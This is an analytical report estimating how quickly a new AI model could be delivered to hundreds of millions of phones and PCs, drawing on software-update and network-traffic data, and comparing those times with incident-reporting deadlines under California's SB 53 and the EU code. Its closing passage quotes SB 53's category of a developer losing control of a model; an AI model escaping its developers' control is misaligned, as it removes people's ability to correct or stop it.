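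Suitable jobs include summarising a million documents or checking a million pieces of software for flaws. Folding@home did a similar job when it helped search for a COVID-19 drug. Researchers can usually run its most accurate type of calculation on only a few dozen candidate molecules, but the volunteers' computers ran it on tens of thousands.

Many copies can also attempt the same hard problem. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999<sup>N</sup>, which is 63 percent for 1,000 copies and 99 percent for 5,000. This works only if someone can recognise the right answer among thousands of wrong ones, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. As with the short protein simulations, if each step of a long task builds on the last, a million copies that can each manage only the first few steps will not finish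 it.

### One model split across several homes

People could also combine devices to run a model too large for any one of them. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, so each machine can hold some of the layers and pass its intermediate results to the next. The machines have to repeat this for every token, so the network becomes a bottleneck.

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* by splitting a 30-billion-parameter model evenly across three powerful gaming cards, first within one data centre and then across Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania.

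| | One data centre | Three states |
|---|---|---|
| Connection speed | 45,000 Mbit/s | 331 and 76.5 Mbit/s |
| Network transfer time | 10 ms | 58 ms |
| Share of total time spent on transfer | 17.8% | 56.6% |

Across the three states, network transfers took more time than calculation. Each transfer carried 416 KB because the machines were writing 32 texts at once. That is 13 KB per token for each text, about 3,000 times the size of the token.

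Chen and colleagues then built a faster system, BloomBee, which compresses the intermediate results and lets each card work on some texts while others are in transit. With connections limited to 20 Mbit/s, the low end for home broadband, it wrote 67 tokens per second across 32 texts. Each text therefore grew by about two tokens per second, which is too slow for a chat but useful for jobs that can wait. They simulated the slow connections inside a data centre, so the system might run more slowly across real homes.

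In a test over the public internet reported in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), a conventional chain of machines that generated one token at a time reached a similar speed, only 2.8 to 2.9 tokens per second. The BlockTrain system avoids most of the delay by sending a whole text through the chain in one pass, but the tests measured only its speed, not the quality of the text.

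Phones would be slower still. An 80-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 40 GB, or 4 GB on each of ten phones. Suppose each phone reads its part of the weights at 60 GB per second and then needs 30 milliseconds to reach the next phone:

- Each phone takes 4 ÷ 60 = 0.067 seconds, plus 0.03 seconds for the network.
- One token takes 10 × 0.097 = 0.97 seconds.
- An answer of 5,000 tokens takes 81 minutes.

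The phones could generate about 10 tokens per second in total by working on ten texts in rotation. If each phone ran its own 4 GB model instead, they could generate 150. Splitting the model cuts output by more than nine-tenths but allows the phones to run a model ten times as large.

The chain also breaks if any phone drops out. If each phone has a 5 percent chance of dropping out during those 81 minutes, the chance that all ten stay to the end is 60 percent. A replacement would first have to download the missing phone's 4 GB share of the model, unless it already had it.

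## Steam and the time needed to carry the files

Sending 4 GB to one phone is easy, but 500 million phones downloading it in the same week might overload the networks that connect them. Steam, the main online store for PC games, is a useful comparison because its customers download files this large or larger every day. Its owner, Valve, delivered about 80 exabytes (EB, or billions of gigabytes) in 2024 and 100 EB in 2025, according to PC Gamer's *Valve says Steam users downloaded 100 exabytes of games in 2025*. The 2025 total averages 274 petabytes (PB, or millions of gigabytes) a day, or 68 million copies of a 4 GB model.

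### The load from 100 million and 500 million copies

For a 4 GB file the calculation is short:

- 100 million copies × 4 GB = 400 PB, or 0.4 EB. Steam delivers that much in 400 ÷ 274 = 1.5 days.
- 500 million copies × 4 GB = 2,000 PB, or 2 EB. Steam delivers that much in 2,000 ÷ 274 = 7.3 days.

Steam's 274 PB a day averages about 25 terabits per second (Tbps) (274 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 86,400 seconds). Delivering 2 EB in 24 hours requires an average of 185 Tbps, more than seven times as much.

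| Model size | Copies | Total data | Days at Steam's average | Speed needed to finish in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 100 million | 0.1 EB | 0.4 | 9 Tbps |
| 1 GB | 500 million | 0.5 EB | 1.8 | 46 Tbps |
| 4 GB | 100 million | 0.4 EB | 1.5 | 37 Tbps |
| 4 GB | 500 million | 2 EB | 7.3 | 185 Tbps |
| 16 GB | 100 million | 1.6 EB | 5.8 | 148 Tbps |
| 16 GB | 500 million | 8 EB | 29 | 741 Tbps |

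The last row is only a test of the network, since few phones have enough memory for a 16 GB model.

Steam's average traffic reflects how many games people download, and its servers must handle more than the average on busy days. TechSpot estimates that this traffic has probably grown more than tenfold in a decade. If it grew by 25 percent in 2026, as it did in 2025, Steam would now deliver 2 EB in 5.8 days.

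Even 2 EB is modest compared with all internet traffic. *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU), estimates 7.3 zettabytes of fixed traffic and 1.5 zettabytes of mobile traffic for 2025, or about 24 EB a day (a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes). Sending a 4 GB model to 100 million devices in one day would add less than 2 percent to that daily traffic, and sending it to 500 million would add about 8 percent. If Hanff's middle figure of 500 million computers with Gemini Nano were right, Chrome would have sent the same 2 EB over two years, at about 1 percent of Steam's daily average.

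### Copies near the users

No single server could send out 185 Tbps. Large senders use a content delivery network, a system of servers in many cities that keep copies of popular files. When the first person in a city asks for a file, the local server fetches it from the sender and stores it. Everyone after that gets the local copy, so the file crosses the long-distance links once per city instead of once per download.

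A model file suits this system because everybody with the same type of device needs the same data. Akamai, one of the largest delivery networks, has servers in 4,400 locations. Putting one copy of a 4 GB model in each would require sending 17.6 terabytes, which a 1 Tbps connection could do in under two and a half minutes. The servers would then deliver the 2 EB to devices over short distances.

Some of these servers are inside internet providers' networks. Amazon's delivery network, CloudFront, has more than 1,140 such sites with over 100 providers, according to AWS's *Powering the world's largest events*. Traffic from them never passes through an internet exchange, a building where separate networks connect, so the records set at exchanges look small. DE-CIX (2026), which runs more than 60 exchanges around the world, reported an all-time peak of 29.5 Tbps during a World Cup match in July.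 That is less than a sixth of 185 Tbps, but most of the traffic from a well-planned model release would bypass the exchanges.

### Record peaks on the delivery networks

Older traffic records make a one-day delivery to 500 million devices look impossible. Akamai (2018) announced a peak of 72 Tbps, and Akamai (2019) announced 106 Tbps ten months later. At 72 Tbps, the whole network would have needed more than two and a half days to deliver 2 EB.

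Traffic has grown a lot since then. Akamai passed 200 Tbps in March 2021 (Karon, 2021, *Akamai Focused on What's Next Following New Traffic Milestone*). It reached 250 Tbps around April 2022, during a major sporting event and a game release (Winslow, *Akamai Hits Record Web Traffic of 250 Tbps*), and may well have exceeded that since. CloudFront reached 268 Tbps on 1 November 2025, also because of a game release. At that speed it would deliver 2 EB in under 17 hours.

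A sender could not use all of that capacity, though. A record peak includes films, games and websites for thousands of other customers, and it may last only minutes. Cloudflare's *500 Tbps of capacity* (2026) gives an even larger number, but that is the combined capacity of all the company's outside connections. Cloudflare's busiest traffic uses a fraction of it, and the company keeps the rest partly to absorb attacks.

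More realistically, a sender could use part of several networks. Akamai's and CloudFront's records add up to 518 Tbps. With about a fifth of that, 100 Tbps, sending a 4 GB model to 100 million devices would take 9 hours, and sending it to 500 million would take 44 hours. At 50 Tbps, those times would double to 18 hours and 3.7 days. iOS 27 took about 75 days to reach 500 million devices, mainly because Apple and the owners waited.

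Large vendors also have their own capacity. In September 2017, Apple delivered a major iOS update partly from its own network and partly through other companies' networks. Using other networks lets a vendor handle a few very busy days each year without building servers that would otherwise sit idle.

An independent developer would have to pay for the traffic or find a host that would. At one cent per gigabyte, an assumed bulk price, 100 million copies would cost $4 million and 500 million would cost $20 million. Google or Apple could easily afford that, but a small research group would depend on a site such as Hugging Face, which could limit download speeds.

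### Release days as a test

Apple's releases in 2013 and 2014 show how a popular update affects internet providers. Fortune calculated that iOS 7 downloads averaged nearly 2.2 terabytes per second over the first 16 hours, or about 17 Tbps. This rough figure is based on the share of devices with the new version and a guess at how many were in use, but it is consistent with what providers observed. At one North American provider, iOS 7 made up almost 20 percent of all traffic right after its release and still more than 15 percent that evening, according to iClarified's *Apple's iOS 7 Launch Caused a Huge Spike in Internet Traffic* (2013). The release also raised total traffic at the busiest time of day, which is the level providers have to build for.

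A year later, iOS 8 had less effect on the British provider TalkTalk, accounting for about 50 of the 1,250 gigabits per second at a record peak, or 4 percent (ISPreview's *Apple iOS8 Update Pushes TalkTalk’s UK Internet Traffic to 1.25Tbps* (2014)). By contrast, Converge Digest's *Qwilt* (2014) reports that media traffic on networks that the company Qwilt monitored was 50 percent above its normal daily peak. Qwilt sells equipment that stores files inside providers' networks, so it had a reason to publicise the worst cases.

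Sending 4 GB to 500 million devices in a day would generate about 11 times the traffic of the iOS 7 release. Akamai's peak traffic grew 25-fold between September 2012 and spring 2022, from 10 to 250 Tbps. The model's release would therefore be smaller than iOS 7's relative to the networks of its time.

More recent evidence comes from Fortnite, an online game with very large updates. Openreach, whose lines connect most British homes, carried 388 PB on 30 November 2025, the day of one such update (ISPreview's *Openreach See UK Broadband Traffic Grow 4.8 Percent in 2025* (2026)). That is almost as much data as 100 million copies of a 4 GB model. New Zealand's Chorus network also carried a daily record of 30 PB during a Fortnite update (Bill Bennett's *Winter streaming, game updates see UFB traffic surge*).

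Most of those 388 PB were ordinary traffic. Openreach averaged 298 PB a day in 2025 and 333 PB a day in December, its busiest month. So the day of the Fortnite update was about 17 percent busier than an average December day and 30 percent busier than the year's average.

The average British connection uses 583 GB a month, or about 19 GB a day. If every home downloaded one copy of a 4 GB model on the same day, traffic would rise by about 21 percent, close to the increase that Openreach has already handled. If every home had two eligible devices, traffic would rise by about 42 percent, and the downloads might have to be spread over two days.

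The timing of downloads matters more than the daily total. Openreach's lines are usually busiest between 8 and 10 pm, according to its *Fortnite patches boost record-breaking UK broadband traffic* (2025). If every home tried to download 4 GB in those two hours, each line would need an extra 4.4 Mbit/s on average. Each line averages only 1.8 Mbit/s over a whole day, so traffic would more than double and many downloads would become very slow.

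Providers have much less experience with increases of that size in the evening. Virgin Media O2's record peak, during a football match in May 2026, was only 17 percent above an average Tuesday evening that year (ISPreview's *Virgin Media O2 UK Sees Record Broadband Traffic Spike from Footy Streaming* (2026)). Its network could perhaps carry more, but it hasn't had to. A vendor can avoid the problem by having phones download overnight while they charge, but no one controls the timing when people choose to download a model after seeing it on the evening news.

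### Smaller updates and sharing between users

Steam reduces its traffic by sending only the parts of a game that have changed, according to Sacra. If a developer fixes one level of a 100 GB game, the update may be a few hundred megabytes.

This works badly for most new models, so Chrome downloads each version of Gemini Nano in full. But developers can change a model's behaviour by adding a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, without changing the original ones. A 100 MB adapter for 500 million devices would total 50 PB, which Steam delivers in less than four and a half hours. A modest improvement to a model already on the devices could therefore spread much faster than the model did, but a completely new model would still require a 4 GB download on each device.

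Devices can also pass the file to each other. In peer-to-peer sharing, software splits the file into pieces, and each device sends the pieces it has to others that lack them. Capacity grows with the number of participants. If 100 million devices each uploaded at 2 Mbit/s, they would supply 200 Tbit/s, enough to deliver 2 EB in less than a day. Within a home, a second computer can copy the model over Wi-Fi without using the internet connection.

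An attack in 2025 gives some idea of how much ordinary devices can upload. Cloudflare blocked traffic that peaked at 31.4 Tbps from a botnet, a group of hijacked devices that included many Android TVs. At that rate, they could send 85 million copies of a 4 GB model in a day. But the attack lasted only 35 seconds, and its packets did not have to arrive intact. Sustained sharing at that speed would be harder, and many vendors would avoid it anyway because customers might object to their connections being used to send files to strangers.

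### The last link

Even when the delivery network has spare capacity, each device has to receive the file over its own connection. The times below assume that nothing else is using that connection.

| Connection | 1 GB | 4 GB | 16 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Mbit/s (weak mobile signal or old copper line) | 27 minutes | 107 minutes | 7 hours |
| 25 Mbit/s (ordinary mobile connection) | 5 minutes | 21 minutes | 85 minutes |
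| 100 Mbit/s (ordinary cable or fibre) | 1.3 minutes | 5 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 500 Mbit/s (fast fibre or very good 5G) | 16 seconds | 1.1 minutes | 4 minutes |

A 4 GB download takes less than two hours even on the slowest of these connections. Few eligible devices would wait more than a day because of speed alone, though a phone with a weak signal might have to resume the download several times.

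Data allowances are a bigger obstacle. ITU (2026) reports that the average mobile subscription uses 20 GB a month in high-income countries and 3.4 GB in low-income ones. A 4 GB model therefore equals about six days of normal mobile use in high-income countries and 35 days in low-income ones. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1 percent of average income, compared with a worldwide median of 1.2 percent. Fixed lines carry much more data. Average use is at least 248 GB a month in every income group, according to ITU's 2025 figures, so a 4 GB model is at most 1.6 percent of a month's use.

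Vendors therefore often hold large downloads until a phone is on Wi-Fi, as Chrome waits for an unmetered connection. This delays the download by up to a day for someone who charges a phone at home every night, but it can prevent people without a fixed line from getting it at all. High-income countries have 39 fixed broadband lines per 100 people, and low-income countries have 0.6, according to ITU's *5G subscriptions already represent more than one-third of all mobile broadband subscriptions* (2025). A household usually shares one line, so 39 lines per 100 people cover most homes in a rich country. In a poor country, most phone owners would have to find Wi-Fi at work, at school or in a café.

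The effect on the worldwide total is smaller than these gaps suggest, because phones with 8 or 12 GB of memory are expensive and their owners tend to have better connections. If 10 percent of the 800 million eligible devices never joined an unmetered network and the ceiling for the others were 85 percent, the ceiling for all eligible devices would fall to 76.5 percent, a loss of 68 million devices. A vendor could reach some of them by allowing downloads over mobile networks, but this could use up a customer's monthly data allowance overnight.

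## An estimate for 100 million and 500 million devices

The table lists the measured cases roughly from fastest to slowest. "Time to half" is the time taken to reach half of the population in the fourth column, which is not always the number of eligible devices.

| Case | File size | Route | Population | Time to half | Ceiling | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer worm, 2003 | 376 bytes | Self-spreading | 75,000 vulnerable computers | 2 to 10 minutes | Over 90% | Congested networks |
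| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | About 40 KB | Pushed | 8.5 million affected computers | Under 78 minutes | Not known | Computers switched off |
| Windows Update patch | Small | Pushed | 300 million computers | About 10 hours | At least 80% | Computers switched off |
| Chrome update, 2009 | Under 0.2 GB | Pushed | Chrome's daily users | About 4 days | At least 97% | Google's release rate, browser restarts |
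| iOS 7, 2013 | 1.2 GB | Chosen in Settings | 350 million devices | Under 5 days | At least 71% | Owners' decisions |
| iOS 27, 2026 | Several GB | Prompt, then automatic | 850 million devices | About 64 days | About 85% | Apple's staged rollout |
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | 4 GB | Pushed | 1 billion computers | Probably not reached in 2 years | Not known | Google's choice of who gets it |
| Gemma 4, 2026 | About 4 GB | Chosen download | 800 million eligible devices | Not reached | 5% or less after 3 months | Low demand |
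| Folding@home, 2020 | Small program | Chosen download | 1 billion computers | Never | About 0.1% | Effort and electricity |

In most of the fast cases, owners had no decision to make when the file came out, and nobody held it back. Slammer spread without permission, and the customers of CrowdStrike and Microsoft had agreed to updates in advance. Even with advance agreement, the device has to request the update. Duebendorfer and Frei note that every browser they studied checks a server for updates, mainly because security barriers often stop servers from contacting computers directly. The speed of a "push" therefore depends on how often devices check and how often the server offers them the update when they do.

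iOS 7 is the exception, because each owner had to accept it. But Apple offered it to everyone on the same day, and people wanted it.

In all the slow cases, spread depended on a company or on device owners to act. Apple held iOS 27 back from most phones for weeks, and Google has never offered Gemini Nano to every Chrome user. Gemma 4 and Folding@home needed owners to choose to run them, and most owners were not interested or had never heard of them.

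TelemetryDeck's figures for iOS 26 show how much the vendor affects the speed of adoption. With a ceiling of 85 percent, the daily rate k was about 0.4 percent in October and November 2025. In December, Apple pushed the same update harder to the same phones, and the rate rose to 1.3 percent.

File size explains much less of the difference in speed. iOS 7 was far larger than the 2008 Opera update but spread faster. Only a quarter of Opera users had installed that update after three weeks.

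### Dates for three scenarios

For pushed delivery and system updates, the simple curve gives the time to reach N devices:

t = −ln(1 − N ÷ M) ÷ k

M is the largest number of devices that can ever have the file, calculated as the number of eligible devices multiplied by the ceiling. For downloads that people choose to make, the estimate uses the S-shaped curve with growth rate r.

Each scenario has an early, a central and a late version. The early version assumes that everything favours fast spread, and the late version assumes that everything slows it down, so each is less likely than any single assumption behind it. The central version is a judgement about what is most plausible.

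| Scenario | Eligible devices, millions | Ceiling | Rate per day | 100 million devices | 500 million devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed push, early | 1,000 | 90% | k = 1.6 | 9 hours | 44 hours |
| Full-speed push, central | 700 | 80% | k = 0.4 | 12 hours | 5.6 days |
| Full-speed push, late | 400 | 70% | k = 0.17 | 2.6 days | Never |
| System update, early | 360 | 90% | k = 0.04 | 9 days | Never |
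| System update, central | 230 | 85% | k = 0.016 | 45 days | Never |
| System update, late | 100 | 85% | k = 0.01 | Never | Never |
| Chosen download, early | 1,360 | 25% | r = 0.2 | 25 days | Never |
| Chosen download, central | 800 | 10% | r = 0.1 | Never | Never |
| Chosen download, late | 500 | 1% | r = 0.05 | Never | Never |

"Never" means that M is below the target with the devices people own today. People replace their phones every few years, so a target that is out of reach in 2026 may be reachable in 2028.

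### A vendor pushes the model at full speed

No single company can send a file to all 800 million eligible devices. Google comes closest, because it can reach personal computers through Chrome and Android phones through Google Play. Without iPhones, the earlier count is between 399 million and 1 billion eligible devices, with a midpoint of about 700 million. That count includes some Chinese phones without Google Play and omits older PCs with enough memory, but these two errors may roughly cancel out.

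The central ceiling of 80 percent allows for full disks, people without Wi-Fi and devices that are rarely on. Duebendorfer and Frei add that some firewalls block updates and that some people delete the program that fetches them.

The rate is harder to choose. Chrome updated about 15 percent of the remaining browsers each day in 2009 (k = 0.17), and Windows Update reached 80 percent of its computers in one day (k = 1.6). A 4 GB file takes longer to download than a patch and often has to wait until a phone is charging on Wi-Fi. The central estimate assumes that a third of the remaining devices receive the file each day (k = 0.4).

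- The most devices that can have the file is M = 700 × 0.8 = 560 million.
- Reaching 100 million takes −ln(1 − 100 ÷ 560) ÷ 0.4 = 0.49 days, or about 12 hours.
- Reaching 500 million takes −ln(1 − 500 ÷ 560) ÷ 0.4 = 5.6 days.

If Google started at noon on a Monday, 100 million devices would have the model by midnight and 500 million by early Sunday morning.

In the early version, network capacity limits how fast the model spreads. At the Windows Update rate, 500 million devices would have the file after 12 hours, but the downloads would initially require about 530 terabits per second (Tbps), slightly more than the record peaks of Akamai and Amazon's CloudFront combined. The early estimates are therefore the times calculated for 100 Tbps in the previous section, 9 hours for 100 million devices and 44 hours for 500 million.

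A push through Chrome alone would be much smaller, because Chrome delivers its model only to PCs. *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, a guide for web developers, predicts that Chrome on Android will eventually use the phone's own copy of the model instead of downloading another. By the earlier count, 180 to 270 million PCs are eligible. At the midpoint, with the same ceiling and rate, Chrome would reach 100 million computers in two days and could never reach 500 million.

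Google's hardware test could cut the number further. A blog post by Voss lists 16 GB of memory among Chrome's requirements for Gemini Nano, and That Privacy Guy gives a similar figure, but many laptops have only 8 GB.

### The model comes with a system update

Apple is the natural example because Android phones get new system versions slowly. By the earlier count, between 100 million and 360 million iPhones could run a 4 GB model, with a midpoint of 230 million. Even if all of them installed the update, Apple alone could not reach 500 million devices.

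The central rate is iOS 27's average from its release to the end of November, which comes to k = 0.016 with a ceiling of 85 percent.

- The most devices that can have the file is M = 230 × 0.85 = 196 million.
- Reaching 100 million takes −ln(1 − 100 ÷ 196) ÷ 0.016 = 45 days.

Owners of recent iPhones update sooner than average, so the true date could be somewhat earlier. The late version uses k = 0.01, which is close to the average for iOS 26 in its first three and a half months.

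The early version of the estimate uses the rate of a smaller update. iOS 26.5 reached 47 percent of devices in 20 days, which gives k = 0.04. iOS 18.6 spread at a similar rate. According to TelemetryDeck, it first appeared among the most used versions in July 2025 and passed 70 percent in the first half of September. If Apple added the model to an update like these, 100 million iPhones could have it after 9 days under the early version's other assumptions, or 18 days under the central version's.

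Strong demand could make the spread even faster if Apple let people have the update right away. iOS 7 spread at about 22 percent a day in its first five days. At that rate, the central estimate for reaching 100 million devices falls from 45 days to a little over three days.

Several companies would have to send out the same model to reach 500 million devices through system updates. If the makers of all 800 million eligible devices did so on the same day, and their customers installed the update as quickly as iPhone owners installed iOS 27, the total would pass 100 million after 10 days and 500 million after 83 days. This estimate is optimistic because new versions of Android spread slowly.

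### An open-weight model spreads by chosen download

An open-weight model can run on eligible devices from any manufacturer, so its ceiling depends on how many owners want it. Gemma 4 was probably on 2 to 40 million devices after about three months. A far more capable model would attract more people, so the central ceiling is 10 percent of eligible devices. That is 80 million devices, twice the top of Gemma 4's range but still short of 100 million.

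Reaching 100 million devices requires 12.5 percent of the owners of the 800 million eligible devices to install the model, and reaching 500 million requires 62.5 percent. Even Threads signed up less than 10 percent of Instagram's users in its first five days.

In the early version, 25 percent of 1,360 million devices eventually have the model, so M is 340 million. The calculation starts with 1 million devices on the day of release and uses r = 0.2, which is close to the early growth rate of Folding@home and the second-week growth rate of Qwen3.5-4B.

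- The starting share of the ceiling is F₀ = 1 ÷ 340 = 0.0029.
- At 100 million devices, the share is F = 100 ÷ 340 = 0.294.
- The time between them is ln[(0.294 ÷ 0.706) × (0.9971 ÷ 0.0029)] ÷ 0.2 = 25 days.

Keeping up that growth rate for 25 days would be unusual. Qwen3.5-4B's rate had fallen to 0.07 by the second half of its first month. At r = 0.1, the same growth would take 50 days.

The ceiling matters mainly if it falls below the target number of devices. In the early version, lowering it from 25 to 10 percent adds only five days to the time needed to reach 100 million, because 136 million devices can still have the model. At 7 percent, only 95 million can, so the model never reaches 100 million.

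If a popular app included the weights in an update, the model would spread by pushed delivery instead.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the central version of the full-speed push and changes one assumption at a time. The vendor can use 100 Tbps of network capacity unless otherwise noted.

| Change | 100 million devices | 500 million devices |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 hours | 5.6 days |
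| 400 million eligible devices | 22 hours | Never |
| 1,000 million eligible devices | 9 hours | 2.5 days |
| Ceiling of 70% | 14 hours | Never |
| Ceiling of 90% | 10 hours | 3.9 days |
| Daily rate k = 0.17 | 28 hours | 13 days |
| Daily rate k = 1.6 | 9 hours | 2.1 days |
| Network capacity of 50 Tbps | 18 hours | 6.0 days |
| Network capacity of 25 Tbps | 36 hours | 8.4 days |
| Vendor first tests the model on 1% of devices for 30 days | 30 days | 36 days |

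The vendor's decision affects the time to reach 100 million devices far more than anything else. A one-month test multiplies that time by about 60, while every other change in the table multiplies it by less than four. Such a test is an ordinary precaution, since Apple routinely waits at least a month before it installs a new version of iOS automatically.

For 500 million, the number of eligible devices matters at least as much, because too few would put the target out of reach. With 700 million eligible devices, the ceiling has to be above 71 percent. The central version assumes 80 percent, which leaves little room for error. The first step in finding out whether 500 million is possible is therefore to count the phones with enough memory, and nobody has published such a count.

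Network capacity matters least. Halving it delays the 500 millionth copy by about nine hours, and doubling it changes nothing, because the central version never needs more than 83 Tbps. Even at 25 Tbps, Steam's average in 2025, the model reaches 500 million devices in less than nine days. Capacity would have to fall to about 5 Tbps to delay that target as much as a one-month test does. Networks are the main limit only if a vendor wants to finish within a day or two.

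These estimates assume a file of about 4 GB. A 16 GB file would quadruple the traffic and, more importantly, rule out most phones.

### Getting the model to run on most hardware

The dates above are counted from when a finished file is ready to send. Before that, a new model may need shrinking to fit in a phone's memory, then testing on different chips. Shrinking a familiar kind of model by rounding its weights is quick, and volunteers often do it soon after a release. Farabet and Lacombe count more than 100,000 variants of Gemma that developers have published. But few volunteers can test a model on every common phone, and a new kind of model may not work with existing software at all.

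Google's schedule suggests how long a careful company takes to bring a new model to phones. Google designed both Gemma 4 and the AI chip in its Pixel phones, yet it took about three months to release a version for that chip. It gave no exact date for Android phones in general. TNW reported in April 2026 that Gemini Nano 4, which is based on Gemma 4, would arrive on consumer devices "later this year".

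Features built on the model can add to the work. Google says Chrome's proofreading tool needs its own adapter, which Chrome downloads alongside Gemini Nano. An adapter fits the model it was trained for, so Google would probably have to train another adapter for a new model.

Work done for one product also may not help another. Microsoft's Edge browser shares much of its code with Chrome, but according to the Prompt API guide, Edge uses a different language model, Phi-4-mini, and Microsoft's own software for running it. Google therefore could not deliver a model to Edge's users by updating Chrome.

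This delay gives outsiders a warning only if the weights become public before it ends. If a developer publishes a large model and phone makers then spend three months adapting it, researchers have three months to study what it can do. If a vendor adapts its own model in private and announces it on the day of release, outsiders get no warning before the 12-hour spread to 100 million devices begins.

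### Delivery is not use

The main objection to these estimates is that putting a model on a device changes nothing by itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects on society. One of their examples is that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs will still have to go through clinical trials, which take years.

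Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count both as "normal" technologies, even though both changed the world.

The measured cases support the objection, because many copies of Gemini Nano probably get little use and more than half of Threads' first users soon left. A company that found a far better model on all its laptops would still have to choose which work to give it, check the results and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

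Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. A small model that scored well on tests might therefore be of limited use at work. That part of the objection would no longer apply if the new model could complete long tasks.

However, the objection fails for software that acts without its owner's attention, because such software can run without anyone changing their habits. Chrome's scam detection already uses Gemini Nano in the background, and a website can use the model without asking the user. CrowdStrike's faulty file didn't require users to do anything either.

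Even a small share of the copies running this way would matter. If a background program used the model on 1 percent of 100 million devices, it would be running on a million devices. Folding@home reached that number only during a pandemic, after months of publicity.

Somebody still has to write such a program and get it onto the devices, or find a way to use one already there. Phones also limit what it can do in the background. But these obstacles are technical, and a vendor or an attacker could overcome some of them with a single update.

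The two arguments apply to different threats. Job losses, changes in schools and hospitals, and reliance on AI for advice all require many people to choose to use the model. Kapoor and colleagues are probably right that these effects would take years, so it makes little difference whether the file arrives in 12 hours or 45 days. The reply applies to malicious programs and web pages that use a model already on the device, and to automatic features that go wrong everywhere at once. For these threats, the delivery dates in the scenarios are a fair guide to how soon large-scale harm could begin.

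Neither argument covers an attacker who needs only one copy. If a model can find security flaws or help make a weapon, the danger begins when the first capable attacker downloads it, and the number of phones that have it hardly matters. The slow organisational habits that delay the benefits of AI make this threat worse because they also delay defence. In Qualys's data, about 60 percent of urgent flaws were still open after a week. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when a model isn't safe by design and attackers have access to it.

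## What can be done before the model is everywhere

Stopping delivery partway does nothing against an attacker who needs only one copy, but it can limit harms that depend on millions of copies if it happens early enough. In the central estimate for a full-speed push, the model reaches 100 million devices in 12 hours and 500 million in 5.6 days.

### Five steps and how long they take

Somebody has to notice that the model can do something dangerous, confirm it, decide what to do, stop further delivery and remove the copies already on devices. Nobody has timed this sequence for an AI model, so the table uses the closest measured cases and the time limits in current rules. In the table, the EU code is a voluntary code of practice that AI developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, and PlugX is malware that the FBI deleted from private computers.

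| Step | Case or rule | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | CrowdStrike's faulty update | Under 78 minutes |
| Noticing | Chrome's model on Hanff's Mac | 5 days |
| Confirming | Google assesses and fixes a flaw in Chrome, then releases the patch | 1 to 2 days |
| Confirming | EU code: how long a developer may hold back an outside evaluator's findings | Usually up to 30 business days |
| Deciding | A developer's first report to the authorities | 1 to 15 days |
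| Deciding | Talks between the EU's AI Office and a developer | No fixed limit |
| Stopping delivery | CrowdStrike withdraws its file | 78 minutes after release |
| Removing copies | CrowdStrike's customers, 97% online | Almost 6 days |
| Removing copies | PlugX, from the discovery of its control server to the first US warrant | About 11 months |

A language model's faults would probably be harder to notice than CrowdStrike's crashes. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor what people ask it to do. When the model runs on a phone, the company may see nothing and have to learn of a problem from a researcher, a victim or the police.

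Confirmation can be slow even when the finding is clear. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers the most advanced models, developers give outside evaluators access but may delay publication of the evaluators' findings for up to 30 business days (six weeks), or longer in exceptional cases. A researcher who has downloaded an open-weight model doesn't need the developer to grant access and can publish the same day.

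Suppose a vendor responds quickly. It notices a problem after one day, confirms it in two more days and decides what to do in another. By the end of day 4, the model would be on 560 × (1 − e<sup>−0.4×4</sup>) = 447 million devices if the vendor had pushed it at full speed, or 12 million if it had shipped in a system update that spread like iOS 27. If the vendor had first released it to 1 percent of 700 million eligible devices, at most 7 million would have it.

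### Reporting deadlines in force

Governments usually depend on developers to tell them about problems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines appear in the enacted text (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) and in the codified version published by Counsel Stack.

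The EU code sets four deadlines for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm. Each runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. The code is voluntary, and the AI Act itself requires only that developers report them without undue delay.

The table shows how far a model would have spread if its developer learned of an incident on the day of release and reported it on the last permitted day. It uses the central version of each scenario. For chosen downloads, the calculation starts with 1 million devices on release day.

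| Deadline | What it covers | Full-speed push, millions | System update, millions | Chosen download, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | California: imminent risk of death or serious injury | 185 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 2 days | EU: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 308 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 5 days | EU: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 484 | 15 | 1.6 |
| 10 days | EU: a death | 550 | 29 | 2.7 |
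| 15 days | California: other critical incidents; EU: serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 559 | 42 | 4.3 |

Even the shortest reporting deadline is too long for a full-speed push, because the model reaches more than 100 million devices before the report is due. For system updates and chosen downloads, all the deadlines are short enough to be useful if the incident happens early. If it happens on day 30 and the developer reports it on day 45, the system update will have just reached 100 million devices.

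A report also only starts the government's work. Under the EU code, a developer has to follow up on its first report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A model sent out with a system update could reach 75 million devices before the first follow-up arrived.

The larger weakness is what starts the clock. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require that somebody has already been hurt or that a catastrophe has occurred:

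- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
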